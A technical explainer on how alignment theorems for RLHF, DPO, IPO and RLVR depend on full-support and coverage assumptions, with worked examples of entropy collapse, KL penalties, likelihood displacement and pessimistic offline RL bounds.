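# Alignment guarantees that assume full support, and training that makes policies deterministic

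## Support, coverage and determinism: what the terms mean

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Alignment training shifts these probabilities towards responses that people prefer or that pass some check. Many theorems about when such training finds the best available behaviour assume full support, meaning that some model gives every relevant response a probability above zero, or above a stated floor. But preference training and reinforcement learning tend to concentrate probability on a few responses and leave the rest with very little.

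*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a popular method for training on human preferences and proved that it can represent any reward function, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The proof's full-support assumption is easy to miss because the main text states the theorem "under mild assumptions" and leaves the full condition to the appendix. The reference model, a fixed model that is usually the starting point of training, must assign positive probability to every answer to every prompt.

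In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) trained a two-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They left over-length responses out of the update and sampled only from the more probable tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a model's text. Within 100 steps, the model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the next token, fell from about 0.30 to 0.07. Such a rapid fall is called entropy collapse. Entropy does not always collapse, however. When they counted over-length responses as failures instead, it rose sharply and accuracy dropped to zero by step 50.

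The collapsing run does not by itself contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns the reference model, which stays frozen, while the run changed the model in training. It is therefore necessary to identify which model's support a guarantee requires. This distinction matters more because developers often use the trained model from one stage as the reference model for the next.

### Policies, references and training pipelines

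A policy is a language model treated as a rule that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y given a prompt x. The model generates one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The learner is the policy being trained. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed model that training starts from or that a penalty keeps the learner close to.

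Most of the theory describes human preferences with the Bradley-Terry model. In this model, each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)). If the two rewards are equal, this probability is 50%. If the reward for y₁ is higher by 1, it is 73%, and no finite gap raises it to 100%.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). They then sample pairs of answers from this model, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, they train the policy to earn a high score from the reward model, minus a penalty for moving away from π_ref, the supervised model.

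Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the stored pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against π_ref. Ideally π_ref is the model that wrote the pairs. Developers who reuse a public dataset may not have that model, and in this case Rafailov and colleagues fit a substitute to the preferred answers. The model that the learner is measured against can therefore differ from the model that produced the data. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) accordingly write μ for the policy that supplied the responses, although they set μ equal to π_ref for their main results.

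Wang and colleagues' run used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a later family of methods in which a program checks the final answer and no human preferences are used.

### The measures, on three responses

In this example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The table shows the reference policy, a trained policy that has moved most of its probability to C, and a deterministic policy that always answers C.

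| | Reference | Trained | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, B, C | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.01, 0.90 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Largest density ratio | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 1.79 | 2.30 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 2.11 | infinite |
| Average density ratio | 1 | 8.12 | 10 |
| χ² divergence | 0 | 3.56 | 4.50 |

The support of a policy is the set of responses to which it gives positive probability. The reference and the trained policy have all three responses in their support, while the deterministic policy has only C. Entropy is the average of −log π(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy, measured here in nats (natural log). The density ratio of a response is its probability under one policy divided by its probability under another. For C, the ratio of the trained policy to the reference is 0.90/0.10 = 9.

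The remaining rows average this ratio in different ways. Reverse KL, the usual penalty in RLHF, is the average logarithm of π/π_ref over responses from the learner. Forward KL is the average logarithm of π_ref/π over responses from the reference. Song and colleagues point out that estimating reverse KL requires fresh samples from the learner, whereas stored samples from the reference are enough for forward KL.

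The χ² divergence uses the ratio itself rather than its logarithm. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define it as half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference's responses. They also use the average of π/π_ref over the learner's responses as a coverage coefficient, which measures how well data from the reference cover a given policy; smaller is better. This coefficient equals 1 plus twice the χ² divergence, as the table shows. Reverse KL can never exceed twice the χ² divergence, but no similar bound holds in the other direction. If C's reference probability were 0.001 instead of 0.10, the reverse KL of a policy that always answers C would rise from 2.3 to only 6.9, while its average ratio would rise from 10 to 1,000.

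The policy in the deterministic column has dropped two of the three responses, including one that the reference gave 40% of the time, yet its reverse KL is only 2.30. Only forward KL is infinite here. Reverse KL and χ² stay finite when the learner drops a response, but become infinite when it gives probability to a response that the reference never produces. Much of the later argument depends on this asymmetry.

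Entropy can be measured over next tokens or over final answers, and the results can differ. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) measured both and found that in some RLVR models token entropy rose while answer entropy fell. High certainty about single tokens also need not mean a fixed response. In the reinforcement learning runs plotted in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), between 68% and 85% of tokens had a probability above 0.99. That is close to determinism at most steps, though much of any text is predictable anyway. Even so, a response of 500 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a total probability of about 0.7%.

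### Three meanings of full support

**Exact positivity** means that every response has a probability above zero, however small. This is the condition in the DPO appendix, and standard language models meet it automatically. The network computes a score, or logit, for each token, and the softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides by their sum. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so, rounding aside, every token and hence every finite response keeps some probability, even after ordinary training. This is why Huang and colleagues can assume a positive π_ref "without loss of generality".

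Decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text, can take exact positivity away again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which makes any model deterministic. Other common rules discard the unlikely tokens and sample from what remains; *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) gives compact definitions:

- top-k keeps the k most probable tokens;
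- top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p;
- min-p keeps tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability;
- ε-sampling keeps tokens above a fixed probability ε.

The kept probabilities are then scaled up to sum to one, and all the others become exactly zero. Temperature instead raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, which sharpens the distribution for T below 1 but removes no responses. At T = 0.5, the trained policy in the table would still give response B about 0.01% of the time, instead of 1%.

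How much a truncation rule removes depends on how concentrated the policy is. Suppose the three responses are single tokens and top-p is applied with p = 0.95. Under the reference policy, A and B have a combined probability of only 0.90, so top-p also keeps C. Under the trained policy, C and A have a combined probability of 0.99, so the same setting removes B.

This matters most when the truncated text goes back into training. The sampler then never produces some tokens to which the learner still gives positive probability, so some responses possible for the learner cannot appear in the data, and absolute continuity fails. *Stale but Stable* (2026) sets out two remedies. One is to switch truncation off during sampling, as its experiments do. The other is to apply the sampler's mask inside the learner, which makes the two supports match by shrinking the learner's. Wang and colleagues surveyed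 training frameworks and published recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their sampler, seven trained with truncation, or with a temperature that the learner did not apply, and made no correction. The problem seems to be real but not the norm, at least among entries that disclose their sampler.

**A bounded density ratio** is a stronger condition than positivity. Song and colleagues define global coverage as a constant C such that no policy gives any response more than C times its reference probability. This holds if every reference probability is at least 1/C. On a finite set of responses, exact positivity always guarantees some such constant, so the two conditions differ only in the size of C, which is enormous for language. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens. Their probabilities sum to at most one, so at least one sequence has a probability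 of 10^-470 or less, and a policy that always wrote it would have a density ratio of 10^470 or more. Global coverage therefore holds formally, but with a constant so large that any error bound is uninformative. Single-policy coverage is a much weaker condition, since the data have to cover only the policy that the learner should match.

**Practical support** is what a policy produces within a stated number of samples. A response, or a set of responses, with total probability s appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. For s = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this is about 9.5%, so roughly nine times out of ten, a thousand samples would not include the response, even if the policy formally has full support. A 95% chance of seeing it would take about 30,000 samples. If training cut s to one in a million, a thousand samples would include it only 0.1% of the time, although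 exact positivity would still hold.

Wu and colleagues build their measure on this reasoning. For each test question, they check whether a model produces at least one correct answer within a fixed sampling budget, under a stated decoding rule, and they compare the sets of solved questions before and after training. Their rule of thumb is that n samples rarely reveal correct answers whose probability is far below 1/n. Even if none of 8,192 samples is correct, the success probability could still be as high as about 0.00037, at 95% confidence. A question that drops out of practical support has therefore become hard to solve by sampling, but not impossible.

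### Whose support

Nearly all the conditions so far concern the reference, but some theorems also restrict the learner. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) propose a variant of DPO and prove that its loss has a single minimum. They assume that the data policy and the reference have the same support, and they consider only learners with that support. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a learner that gives zero probability to a response in the data, whatever its reference, though it does cover a softmax learner that gives the response a probability of one in a billion.

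A collapsed learner does not violate a condition on the reference policy. For example, supervised fine-tuning produces the reference policy in the table, which gives B with probability 0.40, and preference training then uses this model as π_ref. Raters prefer C, and the trained policy gives B with probability 0.01. If a theorem about this stage requires a positive π_ref, that condition still holds because the supervised model has not changed. The theorem would still apply if the trained policy gave B zero probability.

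Suppose a stage of RLVR then starts from the preference-trained model, uses it as the new π_ref, and has a program that accepts only B. A policy that always answers B has a density ratio of 2.5 and a reverse KL of 0.92 against the supervised model, but 100 and 4.61 against the new reference, so the KL penalty now discourages a return to B much more strongly. B also appears less often in the training data. In a group of eight samples, the number that Wang and colleagues drew for each problem, the supervised model would include B 98% of the time and the preference-trained model 8% of the time. With top-p at 0.95, the preference-trained model would never produce B. If preference training had ended in the deterministic policy, answering B would carry an infinite KL penalty, which no finite reward could outweigh.

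In real pipelines, the reference policy can itself be the product of earlier training. For OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, Wu and colleagues compare the RLVR checkpoint with a reference trained with DPO. They also study ProRL, a recipe for long reinforcement learning runs that periodically resets its reference. Its designers intended the resets, along with other measures against entropy collapse, to sustain exploration. But each reset changes π_ref, so a theorem's condition on π_ref must be checked again.

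In online reinforcement learning, the current learner or a recent copy of it generates the responses for each update, even when the anchor, π_ref, stays frozen for the whole run. The learner's loss of support can therefore break an assumption about the data from the first few updates, while an assumption about the anchor is safe until the next reset or the next stage.

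## How DPO and KL-regularised RLHF rely on positive reference probabilities

RLHF and DPO both aim for the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues derive an exact formula for this policy. Some steps of the derivation require every response to have positive probability under the reference policy, while others need much weaker assumptions.

### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

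For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all responses y and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The derivation has four steps.

1. **Keep the penalty finite.** If a policy gives positive probability to a response with π_ref(y) = 0, the log ratio is infinite and J is −∞. The best policy therefore stays inside the support of π_ref.
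2. **Move the reward into the logarithm.** Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), J(π) equals −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]. The new denominator must be positive wherever π(y) is, which is the same condition as before.
3. **Normalise.** The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not sum to one, so divide each by their sum, Z. This requires Z to be positive and finite. Bounded rewards ensure both, because π_ref always gives some response a positive probability.
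4. **Compare.** Define π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so π* is the unique maximum.

None of these steps needs full support. If π_ref(y) = 0, the formula gives π*(y) = 0, which is optimal no matter how high the reward for y is.

Full support becomes necessary when one runs the formula backwards, from the policy to the reward:

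r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

For a response outside the reference's support, the ratio π/π_ref is 0/0, and any reward for that response is compatible with the same optimal policy. The DPO representation theorem relies on recovering the reward from the policy, so it assumes that π_ref is positive everywhere. Under that assumption, Rafailov and colleagues also prove that among rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref).

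Taking the difference between two responses removes Z:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

In this log-ratio formula, the optimal policy's log ratio between two responses equals the reference's log ratio plus the reward gap divided by β. Two equally rewarded responses therefore keep their reference ratio, which matters later for diversity. The formula requires positive reference probabilities only for the two responses it compares, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues state it with this restriction.

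### From the optimum to the DPO loss

The Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The log-ratio formula gives the reward gap r(y_w) − r(y_l) as β(δ_π* − δ_ref), where δ_π = log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) measures how much a policy π favours the preferred response. The preference probability is therefore σ(β(δ_π* − δ_ref)).

The cancellation of Z is what makes DPO practical. Z is a sum over every possible response, and estimating it would be very expensive. DPO replaces the unknown π* with the learner π_θ and maximises the likelihood of the recorded choices. For each stored pair, the loss is

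−log σ(β(δ_θ − δ_ref)).

Training usually starts with the learner equal to the reference, so the loss starts at log 2 (about 0.69) and falls as δ_θ rises above δ_ref.

The loss needs positive probabilities from both models only for the two responses in each stored pair. Huang and colleagues adopt the convention that the DPO objective, which the learner maximises, is −∞ if the learner gives positive probability to a response outside the reference's support. The theorem covers all responses, but those outside the stored pairs do not enter the loss directly, so the data may constrain very few of them.

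### When "without loss of generality" is harmless

An untruncated softmax model always satisfies the assumption that π_ref is positive. For other references, the assumption is harmless if the data come from π_ref and the guarantee compares the learner only with policies whose support lies within π_ref's. Responses outside π_ref's support then never appear in the data, and the KL penalty gives them zero probability under the optimal policy, so removing them from the set of responses does not change the problem.

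Huang and colleagues sample their data from π_ref, and their error bounds contain a separate coverage coefficient. This coefficient would be infinite if the comparison policy used a response that the reference never produces, so the assumption doesn't hide a lack of coverage.

The loss studied by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues has more than one minimiser when μ, the policy that supplied the data, has a smaller support than π_ref. In their example with three responses, π_ref is uniform over all three, but the data contain only the first two. The loss then fixes the ratio between the first two probabilities and leaves the third free. If the required ratio is 2, the policies (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) both minimise the loss. A truncated sampler can also give μ a smaller support than π_ref.

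Positive reference probabilities are also not enough for finite-sample guarantees. The known guarantees for DPO require all-policy coverage, meaning that the data cover every candidate policy. A later section discusses this condition.

### Does a full-support reference rule out mode collapse?

Rafailov and colleagues write that the KL penalty preserves diversity and prevents "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) state a similar claim as a formal corollary in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They train a generator to write plausible but wrong steps of mathematical reasoning, and a second model to detect the errors. Using the closed-form optimum, they prove that if the starting policy has full support, the optimal policy does too. They conclude that the generator "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

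The proof does exclude an exactly deterministic optimum. It does not exclude one that is deterministic for every practical purpose. If rewards lie between 0 and R, Z is at most exp(R/β), so

π*(y) ≥ π_ref(y) · exp(−R/β).

This is the only floor that the penalty guarantees. A response with zero reward comes close to this floor when most of the reference's probability is on responses with rewards near R. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the floor is 0.000045 times the reference probability, so a response that the reference produces half the time could appear as rarely as once in about 44,000 samples. For β = 0.01, the floor is about 4 × 10^-44 times the reference probability, and no feasible number of samples would include the response.

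The next table applies the formula to the earlier three-response reference, with rewards of 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C.

| Response | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.033 | 10^-21 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.00018 | 1.5 × 10^-43 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.967 | almost 1 |

Every column has full support. At β = 1 the penalty is strong enough to keep A, the most likely answer under the reference, the most likely under the policy. At β = 0.01 every answer other than C is too unlikely to observe.

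In Juneja and colleagues' system, the generator's reward ranges from −1 to 1, so R is 2, and at β = 0.1 the floor would be about 2 × 10^-9. They also add an entropy bonus, which reduces the concentration because it effectively divides rewards by β plus the bonus's weight. But the corollary doesn't use the bonus, and they remark after it that the optimum concentrates on the best responses as the penalty weakens.

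The corollary also describes an optimum, whereas collapse usually refers to what training produces. Juneja and colleagues state that they do not claim to find the equilibrium of their game. And since a softmax generator has full support even without a penalty, the corollary rules out a loss of full support that ordinary training could not produce anyway. People usually fear a loss of practical support, which remains possible.

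### Deterministic preferences and IPO

The floor exp(−R/β) depends on bounded rewards, but Bradley-Terry rewards can be unbounded. If people prefer y_w to y_l with probability p, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). By the log-ratio formula, the optimum multiplies the reference's odds of y_w against y_l by (p/(1 − p))^(1/β). For p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, this factor is 4^10, or about a million, even though one person in five prefers y_l.

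At p = 1, the factor is infinite for every β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use this case to show that the KL penalty can become ineffective. The optimum gives y_l zero probability even if the reference is uniform and β is very large. A positive reference probability does not prevent this, because the reward gap must also be finite, and here it is infinite.

Unanimous preferences are common in datasets, even though they may be rare among people. If each rater has an 80% chance of preferring y_w, three independent raters will all choose it about half the time. A dataset with one judgement per pair always records a preference of 0 or 1. On such a pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as δ_θ grows, so no finite δ_θ minimises it. A softmax policy never reaches zero probability, and how close it gets depends on when training stops. RLHF has the same problem in principle, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues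 argue that it is less severe in practice, because regularised reward models underfit these extreme preferences and keep the reward gaps finite.

The experiments used three responses with a complete ranking, A over B over C, and one recorded choice for each pair. Training ran for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds per setting. DPO converged to the top response at every penalty strength tested. When one response had no recorded win, DPO pushed its probability towards zero, again regardless of the penalty. These are toy problems chosen to isolate the effect, and they provide little evidence about how fast it appears in a large model.

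Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log odds with the preference probability itself. Each response's reward is its chance of beating a response sampled from μ. This number lies between 0 and 1, so no response in the optimum can fall below exp(−1/β) of its reference probability. For each stored pair, the training loss is proportional to

(δ_θ − δ_ref − 1/(2β))².

The DPO loss always falls as the gap between the two responses widens, whereas IPO has a finite target for the gap and penalises any overshoot. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) similarly explains that IPO's quadratic loss discourages log ratios far from the reference's, while the DPO loss on a finite dataset does not.

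Suppose there are two responses, the reference is uniform, and the preference is unanimous. DPO then moves the preferred response's probability towards 100% at every β. Under IPO, the optimal probability is σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the other response has a probability of 2 × 10^-22. β therefore affects the optimal policy under IPO, but the policy is still nearly deterministic when β is small.

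In IPO, the optimal policy also depends on the data policy μ. In the formulation of *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), the learner maximises its expected win rate against μ, minus a KL penalty towards π_ref. Changing μ can change the win rates and therefore the optimum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF optimum does not depend on μ, because changing μ shifts all rewards by the same amount.

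### Likelihood displacement

Another weakness of DPO and IPO is that their losses depend on the ratio between two responses' probabilities, and many policies have the same ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this criticism of IPO, arguing that there are almost always too few constraints, so the optimum is not unique and the KL regularisation fails.

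Suppose the earlier reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the data contain a single pair, in which C beats B. One learner gives the three answers probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0099 and 0.99, which raises C greatly. Another gives them 0.9899, 0.0001 and 0.01, which cuts C to a tenth of its reference probability. Both make C 100 times as likely as B, so at β = 0.1 both reduce the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.44. The second learner reaches this loss even though it almost always answers A, which does not appear in the data.

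Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log probability of the preferred responses falls even as the loss falls. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses of similar quality and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

To rule out long answers and conflicting examples as explanations, one experiment trained three small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree. After one round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, the models were trained with DPO, and the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point. With Llama-3-8B and a preference for "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this case was benign because much of the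 probability went to variants such as "yes". With OLMo-1B and a preference for "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that gained included "Yes". The same pattern appeared with IPO, and in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning.

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. A DPO update moves the prompt's internal representation towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, their common part largely cancels, and the remaining direction can favour an unrelated or opposite token. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal representations of the two texts. Their theory predicts that the preferred response's probability falls further when this score is higher. The proof assumes that these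 representations can be adjusted freely, which is not true of real networks, but the score did identify the harmful pairs in their experiments.

The effect can cause training to have the opposite of its intended result. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a benchmark of such requests from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high similarity scores prevented this drop more effectively than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss.

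Positive reference probabilities do not prevent this, because training changes only the learner's probabilities. If that learner becomes the reference for the next stage, the preferred answer starts that stage with a much lower probability.

### When the RLHF optimum prefers the rejected response

A low but positive reference probability can also leave the preferred response behind at the exact optimum. Suppose the reference gives y_w 1% and y_l 99%, and 60% of people prefer y_w. The reference log ratio is log(0.01/0.99) = −4.60, and the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. At β = 0.1, the log-ratio formula gives

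δ_π* = −4.60 + 0.41/0.1 = −0.54.

The RLHF optimum therefore gives y_w only 37% and still makes the response that most people reject more likely. At β = 0.05, the same calculation gives y_w 97%. The optimum ranks the pair correctly only if δ_ref > −(reward gap)/β.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if this condition holds for every stored pair. When it fails for a pair, they say, RLHF settles on a policy that prefers y_l, while DPO keeps pushing the learner towards y_w.

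The example does not fully support this. If 60% of the recorded choices favour y_w and 40% favour y_l, the DPO loss has its minimum at the same 37%. This agrees with Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' proof that the two optima coincide whenever the Bradley-Terry loss has a finite minimiser. The two methods give different results if y_w wins every recorded comparison, because DPO then pushes the probability of y_w towards 100%. But they also differ in this way when the condition holds. With a 50–50 reference, the RLHF optimum is 98%, and DPO with one-sided data still moves towards 100%.

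The proof of the "only if" direction relies on one-sided data, in which the same response in a pair is always preferred. It raises δ slightly above its value at the RLHF optimum and shows that the DPO loss falls, but this step also works when the reference ranks the pair correctly. The proof of the "if" direction treats the RLHF optimum as the best fit to the preference data, which requires each response in a pair to be preferred some of the time. Yang and colleagues note that the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of δ_π*. The equivalence therefore seems to depend more on how the data record preferences, and whether they cover enough responses, than on whether the reference ranks each pair correctly.

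Their practical warning is better founded. The DPO loss is lower than the reference policy's whenever δ_θ exceeds δ_ref, even if δ_θ is still negative. In the example, any learner that gives y_w between 1% and 50% has a lower loss than the reference but still prefers y_l. The gradient's weight also falls during training, from 0.5 at the start to 0.39 when the two responses become equally likely. If δ_ref were −47 instead of −4.6, the weight at that point would be below 0.01.

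Gaps of this size are common for full responses. On a preference dataset with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition. The standard deviation of δ_ref was 46.7, while the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20. Log probabilities add up over tokens, so a difference in length alone can produce a large negative δ_ref. The violation rate therefore does not directly measure how often the reference favours worse answers. Multiplying 0.20 by β gives an average reward gap of 0.02, which would correspond to a preference probability of only 50.5% under the Bradley-Terry model. This suggests that the reward scores may not be on the Bradley-Terry scale.

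Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a bonus of γ times the average δ_π to the RLHF objective. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with a margin m that the learner must overcome:

−log σ(β(δ_θ − δ_ref) − m), with m = γ(1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)).

In the example, the optimal policy gives y_w a probability above 50% for any γ above about 0.00054. CPO's optimal policy therefore follows the majority's ranking even where the KL penalty would prevent ordinary RLHF's optimal policy from doing so.

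This margin depends on positive reference probabilities more heavily than DPO does, because it divides by them. For a long response with a probability of 10^-40, the margin would be extremely large, so the reported setting of γ = 0.25 makes sense only if the probabilities are rescaled, for example by length. The exact derivation also contains the unknown optimum's probabilities, which CPO replaces with the reference's. The bound on the resulting error assumes a smallest reference probability p_min and divides by the square of p_min · exp(−2R_max/β), where R_max bounds the reward. With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, this division multiplies the bound by at least 2 × 10^17, so the bound gives no useful assurance at common settings.

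The experimental results are more encouraging than the bound. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a win rate of 32.6% when trained with CPO, 28.9% with DPO and 30.0% with SimPO, which uses no reference model. The 90% intervals for CPO and SimPO overlap. On AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, CPO's length-controlled win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 20.4% for IPO.

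The differences were much larger when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used 20% of the data for this, CPO scored 27.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 17.2%. With 40%, CPO scored 24.3% and DPO 16.0%. CPO's scores fell too, from 34.0% with the original reference under the same judge. All these results come from one eight-billion-parameter model. A second variant of the method, which enforces the ranking as a hard constraint, has theoretical support but no experiments yet.

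## How density ratios enter the error bounds of offline reinforcement learning

The exact formulas for RLHF and DPO assume that human preferences are known. In practice, developers estimate rewards from a finite dataset, and the estimate can be accurate on the responses in that dataset but poor elsewhere. Offline reinforcement learning studies this situation, in which an algorithm must find a good policy from stored data without trying anything new. Theorists in this field use density ratios to bound the resulting loss.

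### From the data policy to another policy

Suppose π_ref supplied the data, and let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the error of a learned reward r̂ on response y. Write ε² for the mean squared error over the reference's responses. For any other policy π,

E_π|e| = Σ π_ref(y) · [π(y)/π_ref(y)] · |e(y)| ≤ √(C^π) · ε, with C^π = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y).

The equality, called a change of measure, rewrites an average over π as a weighted average over π_ref. It requires π_ref(y) > 0 wherever π(y) > 0. The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, which bounds the average of a product by the product of the two factors' root mean squares.

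The earlier reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. If a reward model scores A and B correctly but overrates C by 1, its root-mean-square error under the reference is √0.1, or about 0.32. A policy that always answers C has C^π = 10 and an average error of 1, which equals the bound. The inequality therefore cannot be improved in general.

C^π is the coverage coefficient defined earlier, also known as the L1 coefficient. The L∞ coefficient is the largest value of the density ratio π/π_ref, so it is never smaller than C^π and can be much larger. Suppose a policy samples from the reference 99% of the time and gives one particular response the other 1% of the time, and the reference produces that response once in a million samples. The policy's L∞ coefficient is about 10,000, and its L1 coefficient is about 101.

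Preference data reveal only differences between rewards, so Huang and colleagues apply the change of measure to the error in r(y) − r(y′), where y′ comes from the reference. Large differences are also hard to measure because the preference probability barely changes, from 99.91% at a gap of 7 to 99.99% at a gap of 9. The known bounds therefore contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

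### Covering every policy

The coefficients appear in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008), which analyses an algorithm that repeatedly estimates how much future reward each state leads to. In each round, the algorithm fits a function to estimates at states sampled from a distribution μ. Every round adds a fitting error, and later rounds carry this error forward through whichever policies look best under the current estimates.

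Nobody knows these policies in advance, so the analysis takes the worst case over all sequences of policies. For any such sequence, c(m) bounds the density ratio between the distribution of states after m steps and μ, and it is the smallest number that does so. A weighted sum of the c(m) that discounts distant steps gives a single coefficient C. When the algorithm minimises squared error, the bound on the final loss contains √C times the error of the best available fit, with the same square root as in the Cauchy-Schwarz step.

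A bound of this kind can hold in very large problems. For example, *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a bound for fitted Q-iteration, a closely related algorithm, that depends on the coefficient and the size of the function class but not explicitly on the number of states. However, *A Tutorial* (2025) points out that the coefficient itself may grow with the number of states, and the data requirement then becomes enormous.

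Greedy reward maximisation, which picks the policy with the highest estimated reward, also needs coverage of every candidate. Let π* be the policy to match and π̂ the greedy choice, and write J for the true average reward. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[r − r̂] + (E_π*[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂]) + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

The middle term is at most zero, because π̂ maximises r̂. The change of measure bounds the other two by (√C^π* + √C^π̂) · ε. But π̂ depends on the errors in r̂, so before training it could be any candidate, and the bound must use the largest coefficient among them. This all-policy guarantee ensures that the greedy choice is close to the best policy if the data cover every candidate well, but it is not useful if the data miss one bad candidate.

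In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) derive this decomposition for multi-step problems. They call the first term intrinsic uncertainty. They call the last spurious correlation because a poor policy may look good by chance and be chosen for that reason.

Spurious correlation can be severe even when the best action dominates the data. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove that for every sample size of 500 or more, there is a problem with rewards between 0 and 1 in which the best action makes up at least 91% of the data distribution, yet the greedy choice earns almost 0.3 less than the best action on average.

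Suppose the best action always earns 0.5 and appears 455 times in 500 samples. The other 45 samples are of 45 different poor actions, each of which earns 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. At least one poor action almost certainly earned 1 on its only trial, so the greedy rule picks such an action and loses 0.25 on average.

### Pessimism and single-policy coverage

Pessimism removes the spurious term. Suppose b(y) is a penalty at least as large as the error in r̂(y), and the algorithm picks the ŷ that maximises r̂(y) − b(y). This marked-down value never exceeds the true reward, so

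r(y*) − r(ŷ) ≤ r(y*) − [r̂(ŷ) − b(ŷ)] ≤ r(y*) − [r̂(y*) − b(y*)] ≤ 2b(y*).

The loss now depends only on how well the data cover y*. Errors on all the other responses have dropped out.

Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times an action appears in the data. In the 500-sample example, the penalty is about 0.11 for the best action and 2.3 for an action seen once. Subtracting it leaves values of 0.39 and −1.3, so the pessimistic rule chooses the best action. In general, the rule's loss against the best action a* is at most of order √(C*/N), up to a logarithmic factor, where N is the number of samples and C* is 1/μ(a*) for a data policy μ. The algorithm does not need C* as an input. The same bound holds for the loss against any other action a, with 1/μ(a) in place of C*.

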